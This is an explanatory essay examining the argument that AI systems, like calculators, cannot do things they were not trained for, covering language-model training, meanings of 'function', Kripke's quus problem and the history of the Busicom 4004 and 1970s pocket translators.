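# Can AI systems do things they were not trained to do? The calculator argument and the reply from emergent abilities

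## The argument and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as playing chess, recognising faces or answering questions. One common argument about the limits of these systems compares them to a pocket calculator. A calculator will never translate a sentence into French, however fast it runs or however many sums it does, because its makers built it for arithmetic. According to this argument, engineers also build an AI system for one job. The system may come to do that job better than any person, but it will not acquire unrelated abilities.

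The opposing view is that the calculator argument does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers trained these models to predict the next piece of a text, but the models turned out to be able to translate, summarise and write computer code as well. Researchers call some of these abilities emergent because smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them.

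### Who makes the argument

The pairing of calculator and translation has no known single author, but versions of the general claim are easy to find. According to TechRadar's *5 common myths about AI tools, debunked*, AI models "can only do what they've been trained to do or told to do". Including "or told to do" makes the claim much weaker, since a person can tell a chatbot to do almost anything, and the dispute is about whether it then succeeds.

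The German broadcaster DW puts it most bluntly in *Will artificial intelligence ever rival human thinking?* (2022): "AI systems can really only do one task." Its main example is Pluribus, a program that beat leading poker players in 2019 but cannot play blackjack, another card game. A viewpoint in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM lists more examples. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, could only play chess, and it needed a person to move the pieces. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play chess or drive a car. Programs like these are narrow systems, meaning that each accepts and performs one kind of task.

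These examples are accurate, but they show only that many AI systems are narrow. DW's article later qualifies the claim, acknowledging that the narrowness of AI "is changing". It describes language models that at first corrected misspelt words, then completed sentences, and could by then hold a conversation. The article appeared in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a more considered version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford research encyclopedia. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her list of things called AI includes systems that calculate protein shapes, programs that choose chess or Go moves, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems, face matching and large language models. Selling all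 of these under one label, she writes, suggests a single technology that can do everything on the list, and so "creates the illusion of something that can learn flexibly". In her view the systems are distinct and "all purpose-built", even if some share components.

This seems right for most of the list. A protein program, for example, does not play Go. The large language model fits less well, because it is listed separately from machine translation software, yet a current language model can both translate and converse. Bender could reply that the model still has only one job, since she describes it as a system that models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words. On that description, the variety comes from how people interpret the words. She also argues that claims about the model's "capabilities" extrapolate from scores on finite test sets, and are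 unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right outputs.

Bender also distinguishes several meanings of "generalization", two of which bear directly on the calculator argument. One is success on data that developers held back during training. The other is that a single type of algorithm can work on many types of training data, although each resulting system is specialised for its own task. Pluribus and a transcription program could share an algorithm and still have no skill in common. Someone who defends the counter-view therefore has to point to one trained system with many skills, not just a method that engineers reuse in many systems.

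Michael Edesess, in China Daily (2026), argues much as Bender does, but about a single case. After a chatbot's replies alarmed the journalist Kevin Roose, Edesess answered that it "did precisely what it was designed to do", which was to produce the words most likely to follow the prompt. He may well be right, but a French translation is also a sequence of words, so a system could produce one while doing only this job. Whether the calculator argument succeeds therefore depends on what "job" or "function" means.

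Blair Fix compared AI to calculators in June 2023, when he asked on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, why anyone fears "the souped-up calculators we call 'AI'". He was writing about danger, not range of skills. Fix thinks calculators are dangerous in the way ordinary tools are, since with some physics they help people aim projectile weapons, but few people expect them to end humanity. He grants that machines can simulate and surpass human abilities such as mathematics and chess. He sees little reason for fear because no machine can feed, repair or reproduce itself, and a chatbot that picked up ten new languages would not change that argument. His post is evidence that people find the comparison natural, but not much evidence for the claim about unrelated abilities.

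In *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, Briggs likewise holds that computers differ from abacuses and adding machines "by degree only, and not by kind". He concludes that a collection of switches cannot have a mind. In Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, draws a conclusion about regulation. He sees AI as many applications, each subject to its own laws, and considers the idea of limitless machine "generality" a fallacy.

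A milder position drops the claim about one task. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* accepts that the leading models are "impressively good at writing, coding and math", but objects that they still do not reason consistently, plan far ahead, stay factually accurate or perform reliably outside their training data. The last point concerns how far the models' skills extend, and it is much harder to refute with a list of things chatbots can do.

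### How training works

Pluribus and ChatGPT are both products of machine learning. In machine learning, computers master skills through practice or by looking at examples, according to Science News Explores' *Here's why AI like ChatGPT probably won't reach humanlike understanding*. Engineers write a general calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than rules for each case. Training is the process of adjusting these numbers to raise or lower a quantity called the training objective. The examples are called the training data.

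A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, that learns to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The sentence "She put the kettle on." might split into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. During training, the network receives the first four, "She put the kettle", and has to predict the fifth, "on".

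It does so by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and turning the scores into probabilities. The usual rule is to raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total of the results, so the probabilities add up to one. For simplicity, the example in the table assumes a vocabulary with only four candidates for this position. Its figures are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

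| Candidate | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1.00 | 24% | 1.38 | 37% |
| down | 2.00 | 64% | 1.68 | 50% |
| away | 0.00 | 9% | −0.04 | 9% |
| blue | −1.00 | 3% | −1.02 | 3% |

Before the update, the network gives the highest probability to "down", which is a plausible English continuation but not the next token in this text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. That probability is about 0.24, so the error is 1.44. A confident correct prediction would have an error near zero.

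To see how the update works, suppose that each score is itself a parameter. The training program then lowers the error by raising the score of the actual token by a step size times (1 − its probability) and lowering the score of every other token by the step size times that token's probability. With a step size of 0.5, the score of "on" rises by about 0.38 and the score of "down" falls by about 0.32. This raises the probability of "on" to 37 per cent and reduces the error to 0.98. In a real model, the scores result from a long calculation involving many or all of the parameters, and the training program works backwards through that calculation to find which way to adjust each parameter. The model uses the same parameters for other sentences, so an adjustment made for one sentence can also change its predictions about unrelated texts.

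Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text in the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining. Bender notes that much of the text comes from the internet and from libraries of pirated books. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it is not a good assistant. It may follow a question with an answer, or with five more questions of the same sort.

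Developers therefore train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come from people. Bender describes data workers and users who evaluate outputs, and developers who use these evaluations to set the weights. Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether computer code passes its tests.

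These later stages complicate the counter-view, because "trained only to predict text" is no longer true of a model that has gone through them. If a chatbot summarises contracts well, its developers may have fine-tuned it on contract summaries, in which case it is doing what it was trained to do. Abilities that researchers find after pretraining alone, or that none of the later training aimed at, are stronger evidence for the counter-view.

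After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt, the text it continues or responds to. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so a request for a French translation changes only the input to the calculation.

The remaining term, scale, covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces the industry's standard argument to a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who holds that capabilities increase with scale. Sceptics can accept this. A contributor to Mind Matters (2025) credits the rise of current systems partly to the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that bigger models with more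 data give better results, but still maintains that everything from Deep Blue to GPT-5 is automation. The calculator argument is consistent with larger models doing the same job better, but not with their doing new jobs.

### Spam filters and general-purpose models

AI systems differ greatly in what they can accept and produce. A simple spam filter is among the most limited. It is trained on emails that people have marked as spam or as wanted. It might have one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, so that "lottery" raises an email's score and a colleague's name lowers it. The filter converts the score to a probability and sends the email to the junk folder if the probability is above a threshold. Like a language model, it has parameters, training data and a training objective. But the calculator argument describes it well, because training it on ten times as many emails would make it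 better at filtering spam without making it able to translate.

The Telegraph India's *Hello SirI AI* reports that AFM 3 Core, a small Apple language model with three billion parameters that runs on the company's devices, handles basic text generation, summaries, conversational replies and everyday tasks. Larger models can do a wider range of tasks. Science News Explores reports that ChatGPT can answer questions about mathematics and history in many languages and write stories and computer code. It contrasts ChatGPT with the systems of the 2010s, when an English-to-Spanish translator could not help with French homework.

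The user of such a model chooses the task by writing a prompt. Anthony Bucci, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, rejected the comparison with calculators altogether for this reason. He argued that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses, while chatbots have "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases". People can ask for things that a model does badly, so an open-ended set of uses does not show an equally open-ended set of abilities. But a language model can at least take a request for French and produce a French sentence, whereas the spam filter can only output a number.

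## What "function" means, and the argument premise by premise

People who make the calculator argument rarely say what they mean by a system's "function", and the word is ambiguous. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary's definition covers both what a thing does and what it is for. He warns that an argument that starts with one meaning and ends with the other is likely to be a fallacy. Burgess was writing about theories of the mind, but his warning applies here too. A trained system's function could also be defined by the quantity its developers chose for training to improve, or by the examples they chose to train it on.

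### Four meanings of "function"

"Function" can therefore mean any of the following:

- the purpose of a system, which is what its builders want it for
- its training objective, such as the error in predicting the next token
- its learned function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained system computes
- its training data, including the range of tasks they contain.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) separates the training objective from the training data in the same way and notes that people ask language models to translate even though developers trained them to predict words. The table applies all four meanings to three systems.

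| | Pocket calculator | Chess engine that learns by playing itself | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Arithmetic | Winning at chess | Answering questions, drafting text, writing code and other uses |
| Training objective | None (nearest equivalent: the specification, which is correct arithmetic) | Winning more games | Less error in predicting the next token, then higher scores for whole answers |
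| Learned function | From keys pressed to a number (built in, not learned) | From a board position to a move | From a sequence of tokens to a probability for every token in the vocabulary |
| Training data | None (nearest equivalent: the sums engineers used to test it) | Games of chess | Text on most subjects that people write about |

The calculator column has to be read loosely, since nobody trains a calculator. But every entry in it amounts to arithmetic, so we can talk about "its function" without choosing a meaning. The chess engine is almost as simple, but with a language model the choice matters. A company might want a customer service tool, train a model to predict tokens in text that includes recipes and court judgments, and end up with a mapping that nobody has fully described. *Predictive Minds* (2023) reports a view that a trained language model is separate from its training process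 and need not share that process's objective.

The entry for the language model's learned function follows Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, who also explains how a prompt picks a narrower function out of this very broad one. A prompt can contain an instruction *d* ("translate English to French"), a set of worked examples *E* ("sea otter" paired with "loutre de mer") and the item *x* that the user wants translated. If *d* and *E* stay the same while *x* varies, the result is a function of *x* alone:

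f(x) = sample(M, [d, E, x])

Here *M* is the model and "sample" is the procedure that draws an answer from it. A different instruction gives a different function, such as writing a limerick about *x*, with no change to the model. Schlangen distinguishes *f* from *f\**, the function the user had in mind. People usually measure how close they are by running *f* on a set of test inputs and comparing the results with reference answers. Some functions that people can reach by prompting are good approximations of the intended function, and others are poor.

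### What "the AI" refers to

The phrase "the AI" is also ambiguous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Scott Alexander replies to readers who think of an algorithm as something that does one task. He explains that developers make a Go program by starting with an algorithm that is good at learning and having it play against itself an enormous number of times, which turns it into a Go-playing algorithm. Alexander suspects that people who call algorithms narrow are thinking of the finished product.

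His extreme example of a finished product is a formula for deciding who gets parole, c² + 2a + 99999b, where *c* is the severity of the crime from 1 to 10, *a* is the offender's age and *b* is whether the offender is black. (Alexander gives *b* a huge weight to mock biased algorithms.) It makes no sense to ask this formula to play chess. But AlphaZero, the Go system made by the AI company DeepMind, could learn chess, and by Alexander's account became world champion within a day. It then learned shogi, a Japanese board game. It could not have learned to invent rockets, because it learns only from board games that it can play against itself. Alexander therefore places the learning algorithm somewhere between infinitely narrow and infinitely general.

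The AlphaZero example is a good answer to the view that machine learning as a method has only one use. It is a weaker answer to Bender's point about specialised systems that share an algorithm, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that learned chess cannot play shogi. Language models differ from AlphaZero because users can give new tasks to the finished model.

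### The argument in numbered premises

With these distinctions made, the calculator argument can take the following form:

1. Every AI system has a function, which its builders fix when they design or train it.
2. No AI system can do anything outside its function.
3. The function of a language model is to predict the next token.
4. Translating a sentence is not predicting the next token.
5. Therefore, a language model cannot translate a sentence.

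The conclusion follows if "function" means the same thing throughout. The difficulty is in finding a meaning that makes all four premises true.

Premise 1 is doubtful for the learned function. Developers choose the training objective, the data and the design of the network, but training sets the parameters, and nobody writes down the resulting mapping beforehand. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, writes that the range of abilities surprised even the models' developers, which counts against the premise because it suggests they could not say what their own systems would do. A defender could reply that the developers still fixed the function indirectly, through their choices. They may have, but they would have to test the model to learn what they had fixed, so they could not cite it in advance as a limit.

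Premise 3 is accurate for pretraining, but showing that training also had some other objective is enough to refute it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that developers go on to optimise the models for answering questions, giving advice and making jokes. They also ask why a reductive description should stop at tokens. The same reasoning would make the model "just" a number cruncher, since its predictions are only linear algebra underneath. People reject that description because training aimed at predicting tokens, not at crunching numbers as such. Grzankowski et al. argue that, by the same standard, later training aimed at answers makes the model more than a token predictor.

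Premise 4 fails if the next tokens in even one text are a translation. In Schlangen's example, the best prediction after "English: sea otter, French:" is "loutre de mer". A model that outputs this is both predicting and translating, just as someone moving a pen can also be signing a contract. The example does not show how often a model gets such predictions right.

The comparison with a calculator is meant to support the remaining premise, premise 2. What that premise claims depends on which meaning of "function" is used.

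### The learned function, and counting outputs

If "function" means the learned function, premise 2 is trivially true, because no system gives an output that it does not compute. This holds for a calculator, a chatbot, and even a machine that could translate every language, so the premise doesn't rule out any ability. Part of the calculator argument's appeal probably comes from this version, because it sounds like a restriction and no observation could refute it.

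The argument sets a real limit only if someone can say what the learned function leaves out. This is easy for a calculator. If its display shows only whole numbers of up to eight digits, with or without a minus sign, it can show 199,999,999 values (99,999,999 positive numbers, as many negative ones, and zero). It can't show anything else, such as a French sentence.

The same method does not work for a language model. GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of 100 tokens. (The number of distinct texts is somewhat lower, because different tokens can spell the same words.) The rule that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so mathematically every one of these sequences has some probability, including every French translation that fits into 100 tokens. In practice, many programs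 discard the least probable tokens before picking one, a step called truncation, and therefore cannot produce most of the sequences.

This should not count in the language model's favour, because a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, can also output any of these texts. Suppose a correct translation is 20 tokens long. A network that gives every token an equal chance would produce it about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. One that gives each correct token a probability of 99 per cent would produce it about 82 per cent of the time. Both networks can output the translation, but only the second would be useful to someone who needed it.

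A capability here means a kind of task that a system completes reliably when someone prompts it suitably. Testers can still disagree about how often the system must succeed and which prompts are fair. According to Schlangen, a truly universal system would let an informed layperson obtain any desirable function by describing it in ordinary language. Small changes in wording would make no difference, and the function would work well even on extreme inputs, whatever the training material had been. He wrote in 2024 that no such system existed. A model can fall well short of this standard and still do many things that a calculator cannot.

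### Purpose and use

If "function" means purpose, premise 2 is false as a general rule, and WD-40 is a counterexample. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that its makers designed it to displace water from machine parts, hence the "WD", but that many people use it as a lubricant and rust remover. They agree that it lubricates well, but they do not think people's use of it makes it a lubricant, because there is little evidence that the company has changed the base product to make it lubricate better.

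They contrast WD-40 with Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy. They say its function changed because both its use and its development changed. They compare language models to Play-Doh because developers keep adjusting the models for the jobs people give them. But WD-40 is more relevant to the calculator argument, because it could do something else even though its purpose stayed the same.

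A defender might answer that a thing's real function depends on more than what a company says it is for. Philosophers of biology have studied this question at length, because hearts and wings have functions but, on a Darwinian view, no designer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Larry Wright held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with reorienting the debate. Ruth Millikan and others tie the idea to natural selection, so that the function of a heart is to pump blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. This separates functions from lucky side effects, such as supporting glasses, which noses do but which is not why people have them.

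Training resembles natural selection in some ways, and the comparison suggests that parts of a pretrained model can have functions other than prediction. A sceptic could use this account to argue that prediction is the model's only true function, since its parameters have their values because those values reduced prediction error. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it still produced hearts for pumping and eyes for seeing. Suppose that one part of a network tracks whether a French noun is masculine or feminine, and that training preserved this part because it improved predictions. Then tracking gender is the function of that part, on the same account that makes pumping the function of the heart.

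Robert Cummins proposed a different account, in which history plays no role. *dispositionalism and dysfunction* gives his formal definition. Put simply, a part's function in a system is something it can do there that helps explain a larger capacity of the system. A piston's function is to push because pushing helps explain how a car moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cummins accepts the odd consequence that a heart too damaged to pump lacks the function rather than malfunctioning. This kind of analysis starts from something the system can do and works back to the parts, so it cannot establish that a language model is unable to translate before someone tests whether it can.

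Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, introduced the term "exaptation" for a biological feature that evolved for another use, or for none, and that organisms later co-opted for its current role. Darwin had noticed an example in the sutures of a young mammal's skull, which are gaps between the bones that help it through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles also have sutures, although they only have to get out of an egg, so sutures cannot have evolved to make birth easier. Millikan classes exaptations as functions in Cummins's sense, not in her own. Gould and Vrba say that an exaptation has an "effect" and reserve "function" for what selection favoured. A defender of the calculator argument could adopt their vocabulary and call translation an effect of a language model, but mammals still depend on the effect of their sutures.

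The biological cases also show how much further change a new use can require. Gould and Vrba discuss a common hypothesis that feathers first evolved for insulation and later helped with catching insects and then with flight. Under that hypothesis, flight also required further selection for changes to the skeleton, the feathers and the control of the muscles, which is closer to fine-tuning a model than to prompting it. The black heron of Africa needed less change. It spreads its wings over shallow water to cast a shadow and see fish, and its wings do not seem to differ from those of related species that never do this, though the posture itself appears to be an inherited adaptation for fishing. *Embers of Autoregression* adds that co-opted designs can fit their new job badly, as when humans walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Translation by a model built for prediction might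 have comparable weaknesses.

### Training objective and training data

For the other two meanings, premise 2 is an empirical claim. If "function" means the training objective, the claim is that a system acquires only the skill that training scores. A system that reliably did some other kind of task would refute it. In an example from Nolfi, researchers selected groups of robots for their ability to forage, and the robots also developed a way of communicating. This refutes the claim as a universal rule, although a defender could still hold that it is true of language models.

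An example from Grzankowski and colleagues makes this defence harder. In it, developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict the next token. The first can answer a question about who pitched a no-hitter in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Since the objective is the same, it cannot explain the difference, and the obvious explanation is the training data.

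The data version, that a system can do only the kinds of task its training data contain, is therefore the most plausible form of the argument. Refuting it would require showing that a system reliably succeeds at a kind of task with no examples in its data, which is difficult when the model was trained on much of the internet. People can also disagree about what counts as the same kind of task. Few would call translating English to German an entirely new kind of task for someone who had seen only translations from English to French and from French to German.

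Nolfi suggests a similar but looser limit. He thinks models trained to predict human text will probably acquire only abilities that humans have, because those abilities were enough to produce and understand the text, but he doesn't rule out performance above the human level. He contrasts these models with AlphaZero, which learned by trial and error and so was not limited to what people already knew. His reasoning is sensible for pretraining but less secure for models trained further by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, since that is also trial and error.

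On the data version, if the text contains translations, then translation is part of the model's function and the original conclusion does not follow. Defenders of this version can still claim that a model cannot go beyond its training text, but that text includes examples of most things people do in writing. This may be an important limit, but it is very different from the limit on a calculator.

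### Kripke on what a machine computes

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which function a machine computes. The philosopher Saul Kripke doubted it, even for addition. Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, explains his doubt with an invented operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5

If a machine has only handled numbers smaller than 57 and all its answers fit addition, they fit quus equally well. If someone then enters 68 and 57 and the machine returns 5, it may be a broken adding machine or a "quadding" machine that is working correctly. According to Kripke, no physical fact about the machine determines which it is.

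Kripke answers the natural objection that 5 is obviously a malfunction by arguing that a machine can malfunction only relative to a program that someone takes it to be running. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and what it is supposed to do is not one of its physical properties. Burgess considers this answer the most important step in the argument. People overlook the point because they know who made their calculators and why. A calculator that fell from the sky would have no such history to settle whether 5 was a malfunction.

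The problem arises even with ordinary addition. If a user adds 1 to 99,999,999 on an eight-digit calculator, the result does not fit. Most people would say that the calculator adds and has run out of space. But one commenter on Feser's post, discussing a Texas Instruments model, asked who is to say that it was not built to add only up to a certain size and to show "Error" above that.

Several other commenters objected that an engineer could open the machine, inspect the circuits and work out what it would do with any new input. This seems correct as far as prediction goes. Kripke's defenders reply that even a complete prediction does not establish which outputs are mistakes. Stabler (1987) rejects the argument itself in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, arguing that the standard account of computing a function can escape Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. Chalmers (1996),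 in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers Hilary Putnam's related claim that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton of a certain simple type. Chalmers thinks Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better theory of what it is for a physical system to implement a computation.

Some writers take Kripke's doubt as proof of what computers cannot do. Plough's *Computers Can’t Do Math* (2024) concludes that computers only simulate calculation, and quotes the philosopher James Ross: "The machine adds the way puppets walk." But the essay also tentatively accepts that a computer could, in principle, be better than a human at many cognitive tasks. So its claim is about what to call the machine's performance. Even if a model only simulates translation, a French speaker can still read the result, just as a shopkeeper can use a simulated sum to give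 change.

Kripke's doubt is a problem for the calculator argument. If he is right, we cannot learn a machine's function by examining the machine, only by asking what its designers intended. "Function" then means purpose again, and premise 2 is false in that sense. The doubt also affects how people judge a language model's mistakes. The pretrained model that follows a question with five more is faulty as an assistant, but it may be an excellent predictor of a page of exam questions.

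## Calculators, programmable computers and machines that learn

A pocket calculator cannot translate, and tracing how it adds two numbers shows why. Comparing language models to calculators is useful only if the models share the calculator's limitations.

### One addition, step by step

Suppose someone uses a calculator to add 47 and 38. Calculators differ in detail, but the engineers who designed the chips for one Japanese desktop model of 1971, the Busicom 141-PF, have described its main parts. According to Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, in *History of 4004*, its processor carried out about 100,000 instructions a second. About a thousand bytes of read-only memory (ROM) held the program, and 80 bytes of working memory held the numbers. (A byte is eight binary digits, enough for one letter or two decimal digits.)

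While a calculator of this type waits, its program checks the keys over and over. When the user presses 4 and then 7, the program puts the digits into a register, a small store for one number. The register holds each decimal digit as four binary digits, so 4 becomes 0100 and 7 becomes 0111. When the user presses the plus key, the program copies 47 to a second register and records that it must add. The user then enters 38 and presses the equals key. Starting from the right, the program sends one pair of digits at a time to the adder, a circuit that adds binary numbers.

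| Step | In binary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the units, 7 + 8 | 0111 + 1000 = 1111 | 15, too large for one decimal digit |
| Correct by adding 6 | 1111 + 0110 = 1 0101 | Write 5, carry 1 |
| Add the tens and the carry, 4 + 3 + 1 | 0100 + 0011 + 0001 = 1000 | Write 8 |

The correction is needed because four binary digits can represent sixteen values, but a decimal digit uses only ten. Adding 6 skips the other six. The program then sends 85 to the display or, on the Busicom, to the printer. The designers planned for 80 microseconds per digit, so adding two eight-digit numbers would take less than a thousandth of a second.

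This machine cannot translate for three reasons. First, it cannot take in text, because its keys stand only for digits and operations. Second, its program is fixed. Busicom's engineer Masatoshi Shima sent the finished program to the chip maker, Intel, in April 1971, and Intel built it into the metal layer of the memory chips, so changing the program required new chips. Third, the machine does not learn, and its adder and program remain unchanged after a million additions.

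A language model takes in text, so the first limitation does not apply. The second applies in part, because the program that runs the model is fixed and the parameters normally are too once training ends, but no engineer wrote the parameters. A calculator's plus and times keys also select from a short menu of routines that somebody programmed, whereas a prompt can describe a task that has no routine of its own.

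Like a calculator, a language model in ordinary use does not learn from the work it does, and a million translations leave it unchanged. But its parameters were learned earlier, in a training stage that a calculator never goes through, so the comparison leaves out how the model acquired whatever skills it has.

### Universal computation

The fixed program is the easiest of the three limitations to remove. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a digital computer as a machine with three parts. A store holds information, including the machine's instructions. An executive unit carries out simple operations such as adding two numbers, and a control makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. Because the instructions are in the store, someone can give the machine a new job by changing the store's contents, without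 changing the machinery.

Turing illustrated this with a wheel that has three positions. The wheel clicks round to the next position every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A short table describes the wheel completely by listing the next position for each position and lever setting, and whether the lamp is lit in each position. A computer that stores this table can look up each step and switch its own lamp on and off at the same moments as the wheel's.

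The same method works for any machine that moves in distinct steps between a finite number of states, if the computer has enough storage and speed and someone supplies the right program. Turing called computers with this property universal machines. Nobody needs to build a special machine for each kind of computing job, so if any machine of this type can translate, a large enough general-purpose computer can too.

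The "if" in that sentence is important because universality does not show that a translation program exists, or that anyone knows how to find one. Turing also acknowledged a mathematical proof that each machine of this type, even with unlimited storage, will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, although a different machine may be able to answer them. His example was a question about whether a machine described in a certain way will ever answer "Yes". That question is very different from a request for a French sentence, but the proof does mean that a "universal" machine cannot do everything.

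Kevin Kelly objects in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. He concludes that a very human-like thought process would have to run on very human-like tissue. Kelly is right that speed and memory matter. A calculator with 80 bytes to spare could hold little more than one line of English. But useful translation does not require a human-like thought process, so his conclusion does not rule out a computer doing it.

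### The calculator chip that was a computer

Engineers were removing the fixed program from calculators by the end of the 1960s. In April 1969 Intel, then a new company that mainly planned to sell memory chips, agreed to develop a set of chips for Busicom. The Busicom engineers proposed seven chips, according to Faggin and colleagues, though Intel's *The Chip that Changed the World* gives the number as 12. Marcian Hoff, Intel's assigned liaison, was surprised by how complex the calculator's logic was compared with the general-purpose computers he had used. That summer he worked on an alternative, a simple general-purpose processor that would behave as a calculator because of the program in its ROM.

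Busicom's managers chose Intel's design in October 1969. The first 4004 processors arrived at the end of 1970 and did not work at all, because the factory had left out a manufacturing step. A new batch worked in January 1971.

Hoff intended the processor to be general, so this was not a case of a calculator chip unexpectedly turning into a computer. Busicom's own design was also partly programmable, because the company wanted to use the same chips in billing machines, teller machines and cash registers. The finished calculator had four ROM chips, and an optional fifth added the instructions for a square-root function without any change to the processor.

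The original contract gave Busicom exclusive rights to the design, and accounts differ on how Intel got them back. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan reports that Busicom ran into financial difficulties and sold its sales rights. According to Design News' *Intel Celebrates the 50th Anniversary of the Microprocessor*, Busicom was dissatisfied with the result and Intel refunded its $60,000. Both accounts may be true. Intel advertised the 4004 in November 1971 and, according to the museum, went on to sell the chip for many uses besides calculators.

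A 4004 processor inside a Busicom calculator would never have translated anything, because Busicom had ordered a calculator program for it. The same processor could do other jobs with different memory chips.

### The language calculators of 1979

By the end of the 1970s, shops were selling handheld translators that looked like calculators. *Rewire Yourself* (1979), a column in the American rock magazine Creem, called them "language calculators". The Craig Translator cost $199.95, and "capsules" for French, German, Italian, Spanish and Japanese cost $24.95 each and held about 1,500 words. A rival, the Lexicon LK-3000, cost $225. In the manual for its M100, Craig said it had refined the technology of its 1971 pocket calculator to look up and translate words, phrases and even complete sentences. The Whipple Museum in Cambridge keeps a Texas Instruments translator from about 1980 in a collection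 of handheld calculators.

In Lexicon's patent *Electronic dictionary and language interpreter*, the inventor Michael Levy (1979) explains how such a device worked. A plug-in ROM contained pairs of character sequences, such as an English word and its equivalent in another language. When the user typed a word, a processor searched the pairs by following instructions in a second ROM. If it found the word, the display showed its equivalent.

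The LK-3000's function depended on its cartridge. Computer History Museum's *LK-3000 Handheld with program cartridges* lists translators, memo pads and organisers, and Carleton University's *Nixdorf LK-3000* adds a calculator. So by 1979 a person could own a pocket device that did sums with one cartridge and translated words with another. Carleton places the processors in the cartridges, whereas Levy's patent describes a microcomputer in the handset.

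It did not translate well. Barbara Snell's *Electronic translation?* (1980) sceptically quotes an advertisement that promised customers they could communicate abroad without speaking the language, thanks to "a new electronic miracle". The Grolier Club's *Craig M100 pamphlet* describes the Lexicon and Craig devices as slow and short of storage, with limitations that became more obvious as the novelty wore off. Looking up words one at a time also leaves problems that a larger dictionary cannot solve. The English word "light" has one French translation when it means "not heavy" and another when it means "lamp", and looking up the word alone cannot determine which one is right unless somebody has stored the whole phrase.

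These gadgets show that a machine of the calculator's type can do more than arithmetic. They don't show that machines can acquire abilities nobody gave them, because people had put in every pair of words. A defender of the calculator argument can therefore make the more defensible claim that a machine may do many things, but only things that people have put into it.

### Doing a language model's sums by hand

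If a language model escapes the calculator's limits, it is not because it contains something besides arithmetic. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters. To score the possible next tokens, the program uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 2.5 × 10⁸ operations per token. (The exact number depends on the length of the text, and a few steps, such as raising *e* to a power, need a scientific calculator or a longer series of sums.)

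A person could do all this on a pocket calculator. At one operation a second, without sleep, each token would take about eight years, and a 20-token sentence would take more than 150. The 4004 would have been quicker, but at its planned speed the additions alone would have taken about 22 hours per token, assuming eight-digit numbers, and multiplication is slower. At four bytes each, the parameters would need about six million times the Busicom calculator's working memory, so the person would have to keep them on paper.

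Turing described almost the same arrangement. He explained digital computers by comparing them with a human computer, a person who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper. This person might use a desk machine for the multiplications and additions, but "this is not important". It is unimportant because the desk machine only supplies individual results, while the book determines which calculations come next and what the results are for.

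If the person in our example produced a French sentence after 150 years, it would make sense to credit the whole procedure with the translation, rather than the calculator. The calculator did every sum, but the translation also depended on the 124 million numbers on the paper and the order of the steps. So it is true that a language model only does arithmetic, but this does not limit its range of tasks. Briggs, who holds that computers differ from adding machines only by degree, may be right about the operations, but a difference in degree can be enough to let one machine do something useful that the other cannot.

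A model can be bad at arithmetic even though it does an enormous number of calculations to produce each token, because those calculations are not the sum the user asked about.

### Lovelace's objection

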